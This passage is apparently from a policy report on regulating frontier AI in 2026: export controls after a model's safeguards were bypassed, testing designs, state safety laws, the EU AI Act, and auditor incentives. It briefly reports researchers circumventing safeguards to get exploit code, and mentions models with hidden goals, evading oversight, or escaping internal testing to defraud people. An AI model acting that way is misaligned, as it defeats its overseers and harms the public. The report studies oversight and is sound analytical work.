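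The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described the workaround as unlocking the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's account is more specific, but it comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic also says the order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have little to compare its account with.

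Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June.

The order's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

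The government can stop a release, but not through its testing system. Anthropic received a sudden order based on another company's report, despite months of voluntary cooperation and a large testing effort. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more cautiously, starting with a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Such requests have no legal force, but the Fable episode gives developers a strong reason to agree to them.

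### Three designs for testing

Anthropic objected to the order, but in the same statement it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law. OpenAI wants compulsory tests without a government veto over releases.

| | Voluntary testing, as now | OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | Amodei's and Anthropic's proposals, June and November 2026 |
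| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer take part? | No | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes |
| When can the government act? | Before release, if invited | Before public release | Before or after release, and during training |
| What can it do about a danger? | Advise the developer | Recommend safeguards | Block or reverse a release, or block risky training |
| What follows if the developer ignores the rules? | Possible loss of government business | Unspecified "enforceable consequences" | Fines based on worldwide revenue, rising for repeat offences |

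OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's order, asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once it has enough staff and equipment, to require that it evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Federal agencies would not use frontier models without a recognised evaluation, so a developer that skipped the test would lose a large customer. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

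Leaving the release decision with the developer keeps responsibility clear and spares a small, inexperienced agency from approving every important model. Publishing CAISI's advice would also put some pressure on developers, because a company that released a model against that advice would have trouble defending itself in court if the model then caused harm.

The deadline is a bigger weakness than the lack of a veto. If CAISI failed to finish within a fixed period, for lack of staff or computers for example, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore make the compulsory test optional by underfunding CAISI, without changing the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, argues that most of what the system needs does not exist yet and that policymakers would have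 to build much of it. A law could make the deadline less of a weakness by starting the period only when the testers have full access and extending it if they find something serious.

Anthropic published its own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, eight days after OpenAI's. It proposes that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Quartz (2026) reported that, under the plan, state laws would stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and called for a power to block risky training, as part of a wider plan to slow the race between developers.

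The two crises of summer 2026 allow a rough comparison of the designs. OpenAI's design would have suited the Fable dispute best, because CAISI's view of the safeguards would have been public before the launch and the government would have had to explain why a later report changed the assessment. A legal veto might also have worked well, provided that officials had to show their evidence. But the Hugging Face break-in happened before the model's release, so neither a published evaluation nor a veto over releases would have prevented it. Only evaluators inside the company or a power over training could have.

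The power to block a training run is the hardest to use well, because the official has to judge a model that does not exist yet, using forecasts and the behaviour of smaller models. The developer would know far more than the official about both. A mistaken decision may leave computers idle for months or allow a dangerous model to be trained, and nobody may ever find out whether a blocked run would have been safe.

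## Laws that make companies write and follow their own safety rules

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let the developer, rather than an official, judge whether a model is safe. They require the developer to publish the rules it will use, and penalise it for breaking those rules or lying about them. The European Union takes the same basic approach but gives its regulator more power over the outcome.

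### What the three states require

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The text in AGORA sets no minimum for any of the ten. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and explains that developers need only set out "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

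The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years. It can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also covers serious incidents and whistleblowers.

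New York and Illinois copied most of this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the result a de facto national standard because frontier model developers will operate in all three states.

New York's wording is a little stricter than California's. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the amended RAISE Act, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Developers will pay for the office, which can write further rules and ask for more information.

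The table draws on the laws and on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and adds the EU AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations for the safety duties |
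| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments at release; report to the state on internal use | As California, plus registration every two years | As California, plus yearly registration and audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
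| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 2028 for framework and audit | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The European version

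The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold has it. The Act states these duties in a few general sentences, and a Code of Practice explains them in detail. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission and completed it in July 2025.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to write a framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. It must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. The company still decides how much risk it will accept, though it must do so in advance, and it has less freedom over which dangers to consider. For example, OpenAI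 dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but as a signer of the Code it must still assess harmful manipulation.

The first 26 signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in another way that it does, and it can expect more requests for information than the signers get.

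For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. None of the three state laws includes a power like that to order changes or withdrawal. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, and did not move the dates for general-purpose models.

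*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments broadly agree on what to ask of frontier developers but still disagree about definitions and scope. Their compute thresholds differ, for example, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations triggers safety duties for its developer in Europe but not under the American laws.

### What a fine would cost

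The state penalties are small for any company they cover, and they shrink relative to revenue as the company grows. The table shows this for a company that barely meets the revenue test and one with $50 billion in annual revenue, converting euros at $1.15.

| Annual revenue | California, one violation | New York or Illinois, repeat violation | EU maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2%) | $3 million (0.6%) | $17.25 million (3.45%) |
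| $50 billion | $1 million (0.002%) | $3 million (0.006%) | $1.5 billion (3%) |

The larger company earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, delaying it a week for extra tests would cost about $96 million in sales. A company that thought only about money would therefore skip the tests and pay the fine.

Legislators had considered larger penalties. An earlier version of California's bill set a maximum of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even the old penalties would have been small for the biggest developers, since $30 million is 0.06% of $50 billion.

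The caps apply to each violation, but the laws don't specify how to count violations. If a company uses a model for 90 days in breach of its own framework, a court might count one violation or 90. Even 90 maximum penalties would cost the larger company only about 0.2% of its revenue under California's law and 0.5% under New York's or Illinois's. It would take 1,500 maximum penalties under California's law to match the European maximum.

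Companies may face larger penalties under other laws. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, note that a published framework may also fall under California's False Advertising Law. That law's civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each person deceived as a violation, so deceiving 400 people could lead to a $1 million penalty. The state has also shown that it will sue a frontier developer. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit in November accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public.

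These laws create accountability as Bovens defines it. The developer has to explain itself to the public and a state office, the attorney general and a court can judge it, and it may face a penalty. But only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, and the court mostly judges whether the company did what it said it would do.

### Can a company comply by promising little?

The best argument for letting companies write their own safety rules is that a state board would have been worse at it. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have created a board to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The board would have needed to know which tests reveal a dangerous ability and which safeguards work, and most of the people who know that are at the companies. It would also have had to update its guidance quickly. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice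 between April and July 2026 because the earlier wording didn't work. Under SB 53, a company can make such a change in a month, whereas the legislature needed about a year to replace the vetoed bill.

The laws also bind less willing developers. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Large developers must now have a framework, and they cannot drop it without explanation.

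These laws penalise developers for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. If the laboratory measures 98% and the developer releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. A second developer that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would not break the law by releasing a model whose filters block 80%. A lawyer would tell the first developer to copy the second's wording. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored already used such phrases before any state could enforce them.

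In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, because its coding model had High cyber abilities but lacked the safeguards the framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. To win a lawsuit, an attorney general would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI had misread its own framework.

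A developer can also weaken its promises openly. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause. The law required only that it publish the new text and a justification.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced the article containing this ban with one based on California's law, so none of the three laws now forbids the release of a dangerous model.

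The laws seem likely to stop companies from quietly abandoning what they already do, but raising the standard will probably take something else. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare a vague public framework with better ones, but that pressure existed before the laws and did not prevent the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found. New York's demand for detail should at least catch the emptiest frameworks.

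### The Boeing precedent

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft makers' employees do much of the checking that a new design needs. It does so for the reasons that defenders of SB 53 give: the companies' engineers know the aircraft, and the agency could never hire enough of its own. Boeing has had a large unit acting on the FAA's behalf since 2009. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, the unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them.

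The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched too steeply. Boeing first presented it as a system for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, while still relying on a single sensor at a time. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the extension, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

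A House committee that investigated the crashes blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did the FAA's work said they felt undue pressure. Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does the work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

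The late change and the thin oversight in this story both have parallels in AI. Developers also alter a model after its first tests, and the state learns what they choose to put in a summary. California sends those summaries to its Office of Emergency Services, which knows far less about AI than the FAA knew about aircraft. People who test models inside a developer may feel the same pressure that Boeing's staff did.

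The AI laws leave more to companies than the FAA left to Boeing. The FAA wrote the safety standards and Boeing's employees checked the aircraft against them, whereas an AI developer both writes the standards and checks its own models against them. The FAA also had to certify the MAX before airlines could fly it, and it grounded the aircraft for 20 months after the second crash. SB 53 doesn't let state officials block a model's release or take it out of use. Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, as part of a $2.5 billion settlement, for deceiving the FAA about MCAS, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million.

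In other respects the comparison is too harsh. AI frameworks are public, so critics can spot gaps in them, whereas nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could have spotted one in the MAX's certification papers. Aviation also has decades of accident data and an agreed standard that a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a figure like that for a frontier model, so even an AI regulator with all of the FAA's powers would not know what limit to set. This is a reason for legislators to build up expertise before they fix detailed standards.

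### Before release, and inside the company

SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins to train a frontier model, so it applies earlier than product safety law, which usually starts when a company sells something. The safety framework that SB 53 requires must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model used this way will evade the company's oversight. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

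*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies use their own AI models internally. The paper comes mainly from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. The most capable models exist first inside the companies that build them, where staff may use them with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer gets. The paper warns that a model with hidden goals of its own could help build its successors. It also warns that a company whose AI research has become largely automatic could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

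They also read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be stretched to cover internal use. SB 53, which came later, rules that reading out. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and deals with internal use in separate clauses that are a good deal weaker:

- The public doesn't see the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have published the assessments of internal use, but legislators made them confidential.
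- A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois require the state's agreement.
- The summary can arrive after the company has been using the model for weeks.
- A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would fail the revenue test, so it would owe the state neither a framework nor a summary, however powerful its model.

The last gap is a problem because Stix and colleagues worry most about companies that keep their best models for their own research. Established companies can't use it, since they earn far more than $500 million, but the public still depends on them for information about their unreleased models. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused some internal work on Astra, it told the public far more about an unreleased model than SB 53 requires.

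Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected officials, limit which employees can use the model and for what, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. They point out that other industries already accept controls at this stage. For example, laboratories need permission to handle dangerous pathogens even if they don't plan to sell anything.

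In Europe, it is unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model that its developer never sells. The Act's duties mostly depend on a company placing a model on the market. Its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Code helps somewhat, since its signers agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

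### The contest over federal preemption

Congress could override, or preempt, all of the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered and rejected a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding.

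The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has opposed each of these moves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that only Congress can override state AI laws. This is surely right about the order itself, since an instruction to federal officials doesn't repeal a state law. It is less certain about agencies, because an agency can override state law if Congress has given it the power to, and judges sometimes interpret old statutes broadly. The Justice Department can also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, though that argument would be harder to make against SB 53's publishing duties than against a ban.

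The debate in Congress has moved from whether to override state laws to what the states would get in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wanted more oversight, released a joint draft bill in June 2026. The bill would have preempted state laws for three years and moved the rules for frontier developers to the federal level, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

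The two sponsors then revised it into the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the act's narrower preemption and its auditing provisions and called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far, according to Capitol Releases.

State leaders don't object to a federal law in itself. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The timing of any preemption matters, because a three-year preemption starting in 2027 would cancel the first two years of Illinois's frameworks and audits.

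The three laws also let federal standards replace some or all of a state's requirements. California and New York can designate a federal standard for reporting serious incidents, which a developer can then choose to follow instead of the state's. The standard may be only a guidance document, but a developer that opts in and then fails to meet it breaks state law. A state could therefore attach penalties to federal guidance that carries none. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole law, but the version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows this only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

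## Private auditors and state-approved verifiers

From 2028, Illinois will require an outsider to check each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. Neither California nor New York requires this. The White House accord also calls for an external auditor. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI companies, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

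### Three kinds of checking

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work, and a developer can do well in one and badly in another.

A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its promises. If its safety framework calls for testing a model for biological-weapons risks before every release, the auditor looks for a record of the test dated before the release, but may not have to assess the quality of the test.

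Evaluations such as CAISI's and UK AISI's examine the model itself and may find a danger that the company's framework doesn't mention. Evaluators usually learn much less about the company, such as whether its managers would act on a bad result.

A certifier passes or fails a company or product against a standard that someone else has written. Anthropic, for example, has been certified since January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That standard covers a company's procedures, and there is no agreed standard yet for how safe a frontier model has to be.

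A European scandal over breast implants shows what a certifier can miss by looking only at procedures. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the business records or the implants. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling many of the implants with industrial silicone. Checking purchase records or testing a few implants might have exposed the fraud years earlier.

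### An audit from start to finish

The Illinois law, as the General Assembly passed it, sets rules for most stages of a compliance audit. The developer first chooses an auditor, without needing state approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The auditor checks whether the developer met its duties under the law, such as following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

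The developer then has to provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. It can make the auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. A company whose model weights are worth stealing has good reason for such rules, but auditors who cannot keep copies will find it hard to defend a finding the company later disputes. The law doesn't mention access to the models or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wants either must argue that it is reasonably necessary.

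Auditors can gather evidence most easily when a promise is exact. Suppose a framework contained OpenAI's rule that staff should pause work if they cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The auditor would ask for the log of alarms, pick 60 at random and check whether staff had dismissed each one or paused work in time. If staff had mishandled one alarm in twenty, a sample of 60 would include at least one mishandled alarm about 95% of the time. The sample would not reveal alarms missing from the log, so a careful auditor would also set off a few test alarms and check whether they were logged. An auditor could not use these checks on OpenAI's vaguer promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

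The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material departure and the reasons for it, and recommend improvements. The report must also disclose the audit's methods, the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself, and to send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the law entitles them to a redacted version, so they may learn no more than the public does. But another clause exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

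A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but a finding that the developer broke its own framework gives the attorney general evidence to start a case. This improves on California's law, under which the attorney general first has to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company.

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) welcomes the law but calls the audit "relatively modest", because it checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. It also warns that nobody can audit a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Annual audits could therefore give companies another reason to write vaguely. They might also lead companies to write more clearly, because an auditor who finds a promise too vague to check can recommend a clearer one, and the company must publish that recommendation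 unless it has grounds to redact it.

### California's register and verifiers

California has tried several times to require AI audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis *SB 813* (2026), legislators also removed audit clauses from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in health care, and the state had enacted no AI audit requirement by July 2026. New York also dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act.

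Trade groups argue that such requirements are premature. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called today's AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures, no professional rules for auditors and too few resources. Opponents of the Illinois bill made a similar complaint. NYU Stern's centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for the missing expertise. Both arguments have some merit. The first audits under a new requirement may be poor, but few people will train as auditors if no one has to pay for audits.

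On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes them as a first step towards future audit requirements.

SB 813 creates the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must prove and when an IVO should lose its designation. Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and misleading audit reports. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO reports annually on its methods, funding and governance.

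The bill was originally much stronger, as the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In an early version, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model hurt somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A June 2026 version replaced this with a state commission that would write two tiers of standards for auditors to apply. The enacted law has neither the certificates nor the commission. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and the final one by 37 to 0.

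Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California from 1 January 2029 without joining a public register. The definition, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), includes audits of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. It probably excludes evaluations that only test what a model can do. Applicants describe their methods and list any certifications, but they do not have to pass an examination. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register.

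The audit report must state its limits, including any gaps in the access or evidence the auditor received. This is useful because readers could otherwise assume that an auditor who found no problems had been able to look for them. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the register in a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's whole budget for 2026. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. An accounting firm could afford that, but many non-profits could not. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state can charge less and pay the difference.

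| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Federal draft bill, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it sets up | A yearly compliance audit | State-designated IVOs | A public register of auditors | Audits by federally licensed IVOs, twice a year |
| Must a frontier developer hire someone? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does the check cover whether safeguards are adequate? | No | The law leaves this open | No | Yes, including the adequacy of the framework |
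| Who receives the results? | The developer, then the state and public with redactions | The law leaves this open | The audited company | CAISI, which can refer a case for enforcement |
| Key date | 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Not enacted |

Other states are experimenting with the same idea. Connecticut has passed a law providing for a pilot. Virginia told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether an IVO scheme was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026, according to PRIA, a legislation tracker. A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would restore outside checks on developers' compliance. Smith Moses (2026), another tracker, lists it as referred to committee.

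### Competing private regulators

The theory behind IVOs goes further than any of these laws. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company in the market must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators write the detailed rules and compete on cost and quality, which gives them a reason to invent better methods, including AI tools for monitoring AI.

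Competition alone would push standards down, since the easiest way for a private regulator to attract a company is to demand less of it. Hadfield and Clark would have the government prevent this by measuring results and revoking the licence of any regulator whose clients cause too many accidents.

Judging regulators by outcomes works best for harms that happen often enough to count. A government could compare regulators of self-driving cars by crashes per million miles, but catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose one regulator's clients together had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a risk almost anyone would consider intolerable. They would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, which would leave the regulator with a seemingly perfect record. The government would have to use indirect measures instead, such as how often testers get past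 a model's safeguards. To do that, it would need much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea for companies that join voluntarily. Dean Ball later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. When he wrote the paper he was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that went on to sponsor SB 813. Under his plan:

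1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can ask one of them to certify it against the body's published safety and security standards, with an audit every year.
3. While certified, the developer is immune from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
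5. The commission audits the private bodies from time to time and can revoke their licences.

The immunity would not cover harm from a company's own use of a model. If a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, the victims could still sue.

Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of such a general technology. Nobody sues a telephone company because a fraudster used its network, and a jury with no expertise could set the industry's safety standard in a single case. He also suggests weaker forms of the bargain, such as immunity only for incidents causing less than $500 million in damage, or a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut.

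Ball relies on collective punishment to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer it certified loses immunity at once, including those that did nothing wrong. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a body known to be lax, and some reason to care how the body's other clients behave.

The threat to revoke a private body's licence would be hard to carry out in such a small industry. If six developers were divided equally between two private bodies, revoking one body's licence would immediately expose half the industry to lawsuits. A commission might hesitate to do that, as bank regulators hesitate to close a very large bank. Each body would also earn a third of its income from each client, so it could not easily afford to lose one. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct, which leaves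 the commission with little to use against a body that is only slightly too lenient every year.

The immunity would also prevent someone injured through the misuse of a certified model from recovering damages from its developer, no matter how weak the certificate turned out to be. Lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders might discover that a certifier had been careless, and Ball's plan would prevent many of them. The final version of California's SB 813 avoids this problem by giving certified companies no immunity, but that leaves them little reason to hire an IVO.

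### When the audited company pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who writes a harsh report still risks losing next year's contract, because the law does not stop the developer from switching firms in response.

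Financial auditing has long had the same weakness. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts, and Andersen collapsed too. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors, banning audit firms from selling many other services to audit clients, and requiring auditors to wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a client.

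California borrowed part of this for AI in AB 1405. An auditor may not evaluate its own work or assign someone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there while working on the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed that ban. An auditor can now apply for a job at the developer as soon as the audit is finished. This matters more in AI than in most industries because frontier developers are the obvious next employers for anyone who understands their models.

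The best evidence on the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things together:

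- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings to see whether the auditors had been accurate.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, while the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked in both groups were more honest under the new rules, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their characters.

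The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could act on them, including by shutting a plant down.

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that auditors who depend on the companies they audit may mislead the regulator on a large scale, even about measurements that another engineer can repeat.

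Much of what AI auditors assess is harder to re-measure. Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed even on yes-or-no questions. If two auditors disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate, that doesn't prove either was dishonest. Re-checking would work better for facts, such as whether a test took place before release or how often a filter blocked a fixed set of requests.

Random assignment is also poorly suited to frontier AI. It works when there are hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, but there are fewer than a dozen large frontier developers and only a few groups able to examine them. A developer could reasonably refuse to show its secrets to an auditor with close ties to a rival. A state could keep some of the benefit by letting the developer object to any auditor with a conflict of interest, then choosing from a short list.

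Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. If legislators amended the law, the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditor directly. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, include government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

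### Who can do the work

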